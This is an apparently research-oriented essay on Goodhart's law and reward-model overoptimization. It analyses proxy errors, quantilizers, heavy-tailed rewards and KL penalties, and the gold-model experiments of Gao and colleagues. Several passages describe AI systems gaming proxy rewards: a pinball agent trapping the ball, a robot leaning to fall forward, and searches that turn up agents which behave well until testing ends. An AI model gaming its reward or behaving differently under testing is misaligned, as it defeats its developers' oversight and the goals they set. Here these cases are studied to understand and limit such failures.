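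Human preferences are surely more complicated than a list of 10 features, but they aren't independent across outcomes either. If they were, reward models would do no better than chance on pairs outside their training data. Nobody knows how well such models would generalize to the outcomes a far more capable agent could reach.

Marklund and colleagues' extension to groups of equally valuable outcomes only partly accounts for generalization, because the values of different groups remain independent. In the extended bound, attainability is the chance of reaching any outcome in the best group. If the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a group are attainable under exactly the same conditions, that chance is no higher than for a single outcome, so grouping doesn't reduce the requirement.

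At the opposite extreme, suppose each group contains 10 million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The probability that a given group contains at least one attainable outcome is then above 99.99%, and the minimum information a safe objective needs falls from 4 million bits to about 4. Whether a safe objective needs a vast amount of information therefore depends on why outcomes are unattainable.

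For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. The agent can't reach most of these outcomes because it can't control exactly what its users type, and the exact wording usually has little to do with whether the result is good. So the agent could nearly always reach some outcome in which the power is on, but hardly ever a particular one. Marklund and colleagues' assumption fits better when the same obstacle blocks a whole group of outcomes, such as a law or a shortage of materials that rules out every version of a plan.

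Their theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is independent of whether it is desirable. But people work hard to make disasters difficult to cause, using locks, laws and backup systems. To the extent that these restrain even a very capable agent, an unrelated objective would do less harm, and the information requirement would fall. The assumption would hold again for an agent capable enough to get around them.

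### Limited capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an objective with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. They consider an agent that maximizes

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the best uninformed policies.

A small λ keeps the agent close to policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or people's preferences. As λ grows, the proxy has more influence on the agent's policy. Marklund and colleagues call their result Goldilocks' Law because the right amount of capability brings a gain, but too much leads to catastrophe.

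The theorem doesn't show how large the gain is or how to find the right λ. It also assumes the most favorable proxy that the limited information allows, whereas Cross and colleagues choose the most harmful proxy that passes a test. An ordinary proxy could fall anywhere between these two extremes.

In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues note that such limits also reduce the good an AI system can do. Cross and colleagues favor designs such as quantilizers, which choose from a top share of actions instead of always taking the best one. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, so the designer doesn't have to plan for every contingency. Their lower bound applies only to an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.

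## Models in which a small error costs little

The proxies that destroy value in these models either leave out something people want or give badly wrong scores to at least a few outcomes. If an objective has neither flaw, a powerful optimizer can achieve nearly all the available value even when the objective is slightly wrong.

### Proxies that are close everywhere

Suppose that, for every outcome a system can reach, the proxy score p differs from the true value u by at most ε. Let x be the best of these outcomes and y the one with the highest proxy score. Then:

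- u(y) ≥ p(y) − ε, because the proxy overrates y by at most ε.
- p(y) − ε ≥ p(x) − ε, because no outcome has a higher proxy score than y.
- p(x) − ε ≥ u(x) − 2ε, because the proxy underrates x by at most ε.

Optimizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. For example, if the best outcome has a value of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.05, at least 90% of the value survives. This bound holds under unlimited optimization pressure, for any number of outcomes and any true objective. A system that stops at a proxy score within δ of the highest loses at most 2ε + δ.

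The guaranteed percentage depends on the value of the best available outcome. If that value is only 0.2, an ε of 0.05 guarantees only 50% of it. When value can grow without a fixed limit, measuring the error as a percentage is more natural. If the proxy is always within 10% of a positive true value, the same steps show that at least 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of the best achievable value survives, however large that value is. If the proxy is always within 50%, at least a third survives.

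The bound also depends on the proxy's scale. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the halved proxy differs from the true value by up to 0.5, but optimizing it loses no value. Doubling its scores removes the error without changing any choice, so the bound is tightest when the proxy is first rescaled to make ε as small as possible.

The guarantee is hard to obtain because ε has to cover every outcome the system can reach, including outcomes nobody has examined. In the continuous world of Cross and colleagues, a ruinous proxy can pass any test that allows errors above its tolerance α, however rare. If the test allowed no such errors and could sample every region, no state could have an error above α, because the proxy and the true objective are both continuous, and the loss would be at most 2α.

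A finite number of tests can establish such a bound only if something limits how sharply the scores change between the tested states. Suppose each state has n coordinates between 0 and 1, and that changing every coordinate by up to 0.05 changes the true value and the proxy score by at most 0.05 each. If the two match at every point of an evenly spaced grid with ten points per coordinate, they differ by at most 0.1 anywhere, so if the best possible value is 1, at least 80% of it survives. This takes ten tests for one coordinate but 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. A trained network's scores may also change much more sharply than this example assumes.

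The 2ε bound therefore makes small errors harmless only if the proxy generalizes well enough for the errors to stay small.

### Small displacements from the best outcome

*Formalizing the fragility of values* gives a smooth, bowl-shaped loss as a case in which small changes have small effects. Calculus shows how small. At the top of a smooth hill the slope is zero, so moving a short distance d from the best outcome lowers true value by about

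½ × h × d²,

where h is the curvature of the true objective, or how sharply value falls away in that direction. With a curvature of 2, a displacement of 0.1 costs 0.01 and a displacement of 0.2 costs 0.04.

Curvature differs between directions. People might hardly notice if every building were a slightly different color, but a similar change in the oxygen content of the air could kill them. If the curvature is 0.02 in one direction and 200 in another, a displacement of 0.1 reduces value by 0.0001 in the first and by 1 in the second. If constraints confine the system to directions people care little about, every state it can reach near the best one is almost as good, but the same displacement can be ruinous if the other directions are left open.

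Low curvature protects people only if something also limits how far the system moves from the true peak. Suppose the proxy has the same curvature h as the true objective, but its slope is wrong by g. Its peak is then g/h away from the true one, and the loss is g²/(2h). If the curvature is 2, a slope error of 0.2 moves the peak by 0.1 and causes a loss of 0.01. If the curvature is 0.2, the same error moves the peak by 1 and causes a loss of 0.1.

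The calculation assumes that the proxy's highest point is near the true one, which can be false if the proxy has a spike at a distant state. But even choosing a distant state can lose little value. If two very different futures are worth 1 and 0.97, a small error can make an optimizer choose the second, which loses only 0.03. To make it choose a worthless future over one worth 1, the proxy's errors on the two futures have to add up to at least 1.

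### Two goods that share a budget

Katja Grace objects that omission is a rather special way for values to differ. Her objection is a reason to compare omission with a more ordinary error, a slightly wrong weight. The following example is only an illustration and uses a formula chosen for its simplicity.

Suppose people want two goods, and an agent divides one unit of resources between them, x₁ to the first and x₂ to the second. True value is

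x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The best division gives each good a share of the budget equal to its weight. An agent that optimizes the same formula with the wrong weights v₁ and v₂ spends v₁ and v₂ instead. Dividing the value it achieves by the best possible value gives

retained value = (v₁/w₁)^w₁ × (v₂/w₂)^w₂ = exp(−KL(w‖v)).

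The KL divergence here, computed with natural logarithms, compares two sets of weights, so it measures the specification error rather than the optimization pressure. The agent optimizes its proxy perfectly throughout.

If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, an agent using proxy weights of 0.6 and 0.4 retains 98% of the value. It retains 60% with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 20% with 0.99 and 0.01. If the proxy leaves out the second good, no value remains. The curvature rule gives the correct figure for the first case but fails for larger errors. At 0.99 and 0.01 it predicts that 52% survives, because it doesn't account for how steeply value falls as one good runs out.

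The result also depends on how well one good can replace the other. The next table shows retained value for several divisions of the budget when the two goods matter equally. For perfect substitutes, true value is the average of the two amounts. For partial substitutes, it is the square of the average of the amounts' square roots. For perfect complements, such as left and right shoes, it is the smaller of the two amounts.

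| Division of the budget | Perfect substitutes | Partial substitutes | Cobb–Douglas | Perfect complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 80% |
| 90% and 10% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 99% and 1% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| 100% and nothing | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row represents the same omission in all four columns, but the value lost ranges from none to all of it. In every column except the first, a slightly wrong weight does much less damage than an omission. Whether value is fragile here therefore depends on how much people need both goods together, and on whether the proxy gives one the wrong weight or leaves it out.

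A proxy can harmlessly leave out a good that people want. In the earlier example from Neth, with true value x + 2y and a budget of x + y ≤ 5, counting only y lost no value, but counting only x would retain just 50% of it. Neth also gives an example with the same true value and a curved budget, 2^(x + 3) + 2^y ≤ 20. Here x uses up so much of the budget that the best state contains no x, so a proxy that ignores x loses nothing.

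Neth expects such cases to be exceptions, based on an analogy with bargaining. If the goods were people bargaining over fixed resources, the best agreement would plausibly give something to those whom the proxy doesn't represent. John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which has the same form as the Cobb–Douglas example with equal weights. But the analogy supports only the claim that omitting a good loses some value. When goods are partial substitutes, an equal division is also best, yet half the value survives if one of them is missing.

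Wrong weights don't necessarily do more damage when there are more goods. Suppose 100 goods have equal weights, and the proxy gives half of them 1.5 times the right weight and the other half 0.5 times. In the Cobb–Douglas model, the agent retains 87% of the value, exactly as it would with two goods and the same relative errors. But leaving out any one of the 100 goods reduces the value to zero. In this model, Yudkowsky's comparison of human values to a phone number holds when the proxy omits a good, but not when it includes every good with roughly the right weight.

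Total loss from omitting a minor good is partly an artifact of the formula. If a good has a true weight of 1%, spending a tenth of the right amount on it still retains almost 99% of the value. Spending on it has to fall by a factor of about 10³⁰ before half the value is lost, but spending exactly zero loses everything. Guaranteeing each good a minimum share of the budget avoids this. With two equally important goods and a 5% minimum for each, a proxy that omits one of them retains 44% of the value.

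The percentages also depend on the scale used to measure value. Raising every value to the tenth power leaves people's ranking of outcomes unchanged, but it reduces the 98% in the example to 82% and the 60% to less than 1%.

### Quantilizers

A designer who can't rule out large errors can limit how strongly the system selects for them. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score, then chooses at random from the top share q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), in proportion to their original probabilities.

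A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the starting distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the starting distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If people would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000.

The spiked proxy, which overrates only the worst of 1,000 outputs, shows how the limit helps. If all outputs are equally likely at the start, a quantilizer gives these results:

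| Share q | Chance of choosing the worst output | Retained value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 94% |
| 4.5% | 2.2% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% |

A smaller q excludes more mediocre outputs but makes the overrated output more likely to be chosen. The best q, about 4.5% here, depends on how many outputs the proxy overrates, which the designer may not know. If the proxy overrated ten outputs this badly instead of one, choosing from the top 1% would always produce one of the ten.

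A quantilizer gives stronger protection than a limit on KL divergence alone. Choosing from the top quarter of actions (q = 1/4) produces a KL divergence of 2 bits from the original distribution, and a disaster that originally had a probability of one in 1,000 can then happen at most 0.4% of the time. An agent limited only to 2 bits of divergence could raise that probability to 29%. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. Any such strategy must keep each action's probability to at most 1/q times its original level, and raising the top actions to that limit gives the highest proxy score.

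The unlimited optimization that Cross and colleagues assume would mean shrinking q to zero, which would remove the guarantee. Keeping q fixed preserves the guarantee but gives up the very best actions along with the ones the proxy overrates.

The guarantee is only as good as the starting distribution. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan, or to build a second, unrestricted optimizer and hand it the task, if the starting distribution makes these actions very improbable. If ordinary actions are already dangerous, multiplying their expected harm by 1/q could be unacceptable.

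Repeated decisions weaken the protection, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system makes 20 separate choices with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the base distribution. If each choice does its harm independently, the expected harm still at most doubles. But if the harm comes from a combination of individually harmless choices, the expected harm could grow by a factor of about a million.

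*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the direction of the proxy's error matters too. It divides true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −0.01 in human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 performs at least as well as its average proxy reward minus 0.1. If the hidden part can be as high as 0.05 for some actions, the guarantee falls by another 0.45. The demonstrations can then look safer than the selected actions are, because hidden benefits in the actions that the quantilizer discards may have offset hidden harm in those it keeps.

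Carey proves that if the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but never overrates one by more than c, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization. Full optimization then achieves a true value of at least the highest proxy score minus c, which is the first step of the 2ε proof.

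Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and full optimization in three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded its distance to the right, so the optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the optimizer leaned and fell over. The third was a pinball game in which the optimizer could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers achieved more true reward than the optimizer in all three.

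The quantilizers did less well against imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer was substantially better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where the hidden part was never positive. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of recorded attempts, so they only approximated the distribution the theorem assumes.

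## How retained value changes as optimization increases

With the spiked proxy, a quantilizer retained the most value at a middle setting. People discussing Goodhart's law on forums usually draw this pattern as a curve. As optimization pressure increases, true value at first rises with the proxy score, then peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

The curve is an illustration, not a plot of data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) calls its version a cartoon, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its version as schematic. Such drawings can't show how high true value peaks or where its fall ends. With some kinds of error, true value never falls.

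### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, expect them to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger:

- **Regressional:** the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets better players than a random draw would, but not as good as their height suggests.
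- **Causal:** the proxy accompanies the goal without causing it. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
- **Extremal:** optimization leaves the range in which the correlation held.
- **Adversarial:** another agent manipulates the proxy. A large enough search may turn up options that are themselves such agents, and they would have a reason to behave well until testing is over.

Regressional error makes true value rise more slowly than the proxy, and can make it fall if very large errors are common enough. Extremal and adversarial failures can also make true value fall, and there may be no sign of them while optimization is weak.

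### Normal errors: the same share at every pressure

Suppose true value and proxy score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. The true value of any option is then

V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) × E,

where U is the proxy score and E is a normal variable independent of it. Choosing the option with the highest U reveals nothing about E, which averages zero. If the highest of n proxy scores is on average m standard deviations above the mean, the chosen option's true value is on average ρm above the mean. A selector that could see true value would get m. The proxy therefore keeps a share ρ of the attainable gain, whatever n is.

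With n = 1,000 options, m is about 3.24. If ρ = 0.9, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 86%, the chosen option is 2.92 standard deviations better than average, or 90% of the best possible gain. With 10 options the gain is 1.38 out of a possible 1.54, and with a million it is 4.38 out of 4.86. True value keeps rising as n grows, but more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in n adds less to m.

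Zero value here means the value of the average option. If zero were set two standard deviations lower, the proxy would retain 94% of the value at n = 1,000.

The result holds even if the error depends on true value, provided the two are jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that true value then grows without limit as long as it varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, ρ can be negative, in which case optimizing the proxy lowers true value from the start.

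The correlation between proxy score and true value among the highest scorers is a poor guide to how much value is retained. With ρ = 0.9 overall, the correlation within the top 0.1% of proxy scores is only about 0.47, and it approaches zero as selection gets stricter. Yet the options in that top 0.1% average 3.0 standard deviations above the mean in true value. The correlation falls because the selected options have nearly equal proxy scores.

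Correcting scores for error makes the estimated value of the chosen option accurate on average, but it usually doesn't change which option is chosen, so the lost value isn't recovered. In the normal case, the correction shrinks every score toward the average and leaves the ranking unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant give an exception in which true value has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is equally likely to be 10 above or 10 below it. A score of −9 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, and a score of 10 almost certainly means a true value of 0, so the correction reverses their ranking.

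### Heavy tails: back to the starting average

The normal model assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, usually only one of them is large.

A simple example shows the effect of the error's tail. Half of all options are good, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. The proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and an optimizer picks at random among options whose proxy score exceeds a cutoff. The table gives the chance of picking a good option when the error is standard normal, exponential (exceeding x with probability e⁻ˣ) or power-law (always at least 1 and exceeding x with probability 1/x³).

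| Cutoff | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

A good option passes a cutoff of 10 if its error is above 9, while a worthless one needs an error above 10. If errors are normally distributed, the good option is about 15,000 times as likely to pass, so nearly everything above the cutoff is good. If errors are exponentially distributed, the good option is e (about 2.7) times as likely to pass however high the cutoff, so true value levels off. If errors follow a power law, the good option is only 1.37 times as likely to pass, and this advantage disappears as the cutoff rises.

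Overall correlation doesn't predict these results. The power-law proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, compared with 0.45 for the other two, but it does worst under strong optimization.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the cutoff rises, the expected true value of options above it returns to its starting average if the error meets three conditions: it is independent of true value, it has a suitably regular heavy tail, and that tail is sufficiently heavier than true value's. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper bound, they prove that the expected true value of those options grows without limit.

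In the table, the power-law proxy ends up retaining none of the attainable gain over a random choice, but the outcome is still worth half as much as the best one because the average starting option has some value. How bad this is depends on the options the optimizer starts with. If they are a trained assistant's usual replies, the outcome is as good as an average reply. If they are all possible arrangements of matter, it is probably worthless, as in the extremal Goodhart argument. The theorem covers both cases and can't show which one describes a powerful AI system.

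*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates when the fall begins. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the fall begins when the optimizer keeps less than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation. That share is about half for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% without a fall requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is derived for very small errors, so the figure for 0.9 is rough. In the normal model, by contrast, a correlation of 0.9 keeps 90% of the gain however strict the selection.

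The fall can also begin much later. When true value and the error both follow power laws, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1 if true value has the heavier tail, and eventually turns negative if the error does. In one example, it turns negative only for about the top one in 4 million, so tests with weaker selection would not detect it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also report simulations with a log-normal error, in which true value rises, falls and then rises to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last, because a log-normal error meets the conditions of the theorem by Kwa and colleagues, so true value must eventually return to its starting average.

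### Why a KL penalty does not help

A KL penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors because a small change from the starting behavior can produce a large proxy reward. For example, the power-law error in the table exceeds 1,000 with a probability of one in a billion. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so if a system raises that probability to 1 in 100 and otherwise behaves as before, the average proxy score rises by about 15. The KL divergence is only 0.22 bits.

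Rarer, larger errors can raise the score with even less divergence. If the system instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average score again rises by 15, but the divergence is just 0.0004 bits. The other 99.999% of its outputs haven't changed, so neither has their true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, a system can reach any target average score within any positive limit on KL divergence. With an exponential error, relying on ever rarer outputs doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given rise in score, and with a normal error it increases it.

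The proof shows that such systems exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which could allow true value to rise. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on divergence. Once the reward is large, a system gains more reward by making its rare errors bigger than by improving its ordinary outputs, so it gives up quality to stay under the cap.

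A bounded reward prevents this failure but can introduce another. A stock-trading agent whose reward is capped has no reason to prefer an enormous gain to a large one that already reaches the cap.

Another remedy is a penalty that reacts more strongly to large increases in probability. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. The measure at the opposite extreme of the family is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability increases. A quantilizer limits this factor. In the example above, the factor is 10 million, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows a factor of 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits how far the average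 proxy reward can rise. The proof doesn't guarantee that true value rises.

They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for the true objective. To create heavy tails, they raised the small model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the trained model moved further from its starting point. Higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the problem. Raising the scores to a power didn't change their ranking, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy stayed the same, and choosing the best of n outputs would have picked the same output. The collapse came from training to maximize the average score, which a few extreme scores can dominate.

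### Errors that depend on true value

With independent errors, a heavy tail can at most cancel the gains from optimization. But if worse options have larger errors, true value can end up below its starting average. Suppose that worthless options have the power-law error from the table and good ones have the exponential error. The chance of picking a good option then follows the full curve from the forum discussions, rising from 50% with no cutoff to 79% at a cutoff of 3, then falling to 11% at 10 and practically zero at 20.

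El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected true value of the selected options can fall to minus infinity as optimization increases. In their example, true value has no lower bound, and worse options have errors with heavier tails. The error still averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so a developer who checked only the average and spread of the errors on good and bad options would miss the problem.

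How a proxy's error depends on true value can matter more than how heavy the error's tail is. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case in which true value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and low-value options tend to have the largest errors. When the proxy score exceeds a high cutoff m, the expected true value is about 1/m² for one error distribution and 1/m³ for another with a lighter tail. At m = 100, those are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The lighter tail leaves less value because it makes an extreme error stronger evidence that the option is bad.

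They sort the possible outcomes into four cases:

| Case | What happens under extreme optimization | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | True value reaches its maximum and the proxy stays informative | True value has a heavy tail, independent error a light one |
| Benign | True value reaches its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy among top scorers goes to zero | Jointly normal value and error |
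| Weak | True value stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded value, independent exponential error |
| Strong | True value falls to its minimum | Worse options have larger errors |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any negative correlation among top scorers. The power-law error in the table is strong in their sense because a worthless option needs a larger error to pass the cutoff, and when power-law errors have to exceed a higher minimum, they tend to exceed it by more. Under the later definition the same error is only weak, because true value ends at its starting average.

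Dependence between the error and true value can also undo the guarantee for light tails. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal true value and an error that is normal with mean zero for options within one standard deviation of the average true value, and zero for all others. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from options within that range, so true value stops growing as the cutoff rises. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, the average before selection, but it should be 1, because options near the top of the range need a smaller error to pass the cutoff.

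In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a developer chooses how quickly a recommendation system adjusts to its users, but underestimates how much the recommendations change the users' tastes. The resulting proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. Out of 100,000 settings, the one that scores highest on the proxy has a true value of 986, while the best has a true value of 56,539, so optimizing the proxy retains less than 2% of the value. Much of this loss comes from the formula for satisfaction, which values an exact match to a user's taste at 100,000 and a miss of 0.1 at about 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

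### Drops in reinforcement learning

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward starts to fall as a proxy is optimized harder. They used small simulated environments, where they could calculate true reward exactly, and scaled the proxy and true reward functions so that the worst policy under each scores 0 and the best scores 1. They then optimized the proxy at increasing pressure and measured the normalized drop height, which is the highest true reward reached minus the true reward at full optimization.

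The environments included grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent could slip off, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. Each environment had a true reward function and an unrelated one. Blending the two in different proportions produced proxies that ranged from nearly right to entirely wrong. True reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 results.

That percentage depends on how wrong the chosen proxies were, and it counts drops of any size. It also doesn't measure retained value. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent whose true reward peaks at 0.95 and ends at 0.90 counts as a drop even though it keeps 90% of the range, while one whose true reward climbs from 0.50 to 0.55 and stays there isn't counted, despite missing 45%.

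The proposed explanation for the drops is geometric. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The descriptions of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and expected proxy reward and expected true reward each increase at a constant rate in some direction through the solid. An optimizer starting inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction, and true reward rises too as long as that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower true reward.

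A two-dimensional example shows how true value can rise and then fall as optimization increases. Suppose a policy produces nonnegative amounts x and y, with x + 2y at most 3. People want only y, but the proxy is x + y, which points 45° away from the true objective. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, the optimizer increases both equally until it reaches the limit at x = 1 and y = 1. It then moves along the limit to x = 3 and y = 0. The proxy rises from 0 to 2 to 3, while true value rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

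With x + 3y as the proxy, only 18° from the true objective, the optimizer reaches the limit at y = 1.29 and then slides the other way, to the best outcome at y = 1.5. The direction of the slide switches when the proxy is x + 2y. A small change in the proxy across that point changes retained value from 100% to zero, because the optimizer ends up in a different corner.

Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a stopping rule. If the developer knows that the true objective is within an angle θ of the proxy, the optimizer should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's direction vector. Until then, every objective within that angle must still be rising, but past that point at least one of them would fall.

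For the proxy x + y and an angle of 45°, the threshold is 1. The gain falls from 1.41 on the way to the limit to 0.45 along it, so the rule stops the optimizer at the peak, y = 1. For x + 3y and an angle of 18°, the threshold and the gain along the limit are again 1 and 0.45. The rule stops the optimizer at y = 1.29, but continuing would have raised true value to 1.5, so stopping early loses 14% of the value.

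In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but sacrificed an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was generally smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the proxy is further from the true objective than the developer believes, the drop can be as large as with no rule.

### What is known about the tails

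Predicting which curve a real system would follow requires knowing how large its proxy's errors can be at each level of true value, among the outputs that strong optimization can reach. No study discussed here has measured this for a real proxy, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list empirical work on tails as future work. The closest evidence is about the tails of the proxy scores themselves.

Kwa and colleagues found that scores from Starling, an open reward model with 7 billion parameters, looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts from a chat model. Scores from a smaller open reward model also looked approximately normal on 30,000 strings of random tokens, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. However, the chat model was so unlikely to write this string that producing it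 1% of the time would require about 19 bits of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models the tail separately for each prompt, but it too uses the proxy's scores.

Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but this holds only if large errors produce large scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that they may not. If a reward model gives a disaster a score of 3 when its true value is −1,000, the error is 1,003 but the score is ordinary. This kind of error matters most for value fragility, and it can't be detected by studying scores alone. A sample of 16,000 texts would also probably not include an error that occurs once in a million outputs.

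Indirect evidence suggests that errors depend on true value. In experiments with reward models, true reward, as judged by a stronger model, declined under heavy optimization. This shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, so Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence. However, they note that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

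Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance because nobody can write down the true objective. They add that errors can grow in any of the many respects that a proxy leaves unspecified, and conclude that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. But not knowing the tail is not evidence that it is heavy, and a heavy tail alone only returns true value to its starting average. True value falls below that average only if the largest errors favor bad outcomes.

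## Experiments on overoptimizing reward models

By 2022 researchers had often seen language models' true quality fall while their proxy scores kept rising, but measuring this overoptimization carefully would have taken more human judgments than they could afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of the human judges. Many later experiments copy the paper's design, though the GPT-3 models it used are now several generations old.

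### A gold model in place of human judges

The experiment has four steps:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defines the true value of every response.
2. A language model writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This produces 100,000 comparisons, 10% of them reserved for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn to predict these labels. They are the proxies.
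4. The researchers optimize a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time and track its gold score.

The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-scoring responses more often.

For best-of-n, the standard formula for the KL divergence from the starting model depends only on n:

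KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Picking the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, to 10.

They shifted all scores so that the starting model averaged zero. A negative gold score therefore means that optimization left the model worse than it started, and a positive score below the peak means that the model lost only part of its gain.

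The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Out of 30,000, the proxy ranked a sentence about potholes highest, and the gold model scored that higher, at 0.55.

### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score R:

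- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, twice the peak distance.

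For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The score returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times the peak distance.

These ratios hold for every positive α and β. At x times the distance at which the gain peaks, the model keeps a fraction x(2 − x) of its peak gain under best-of-n and x(1 − log x) under reinforcement learning.

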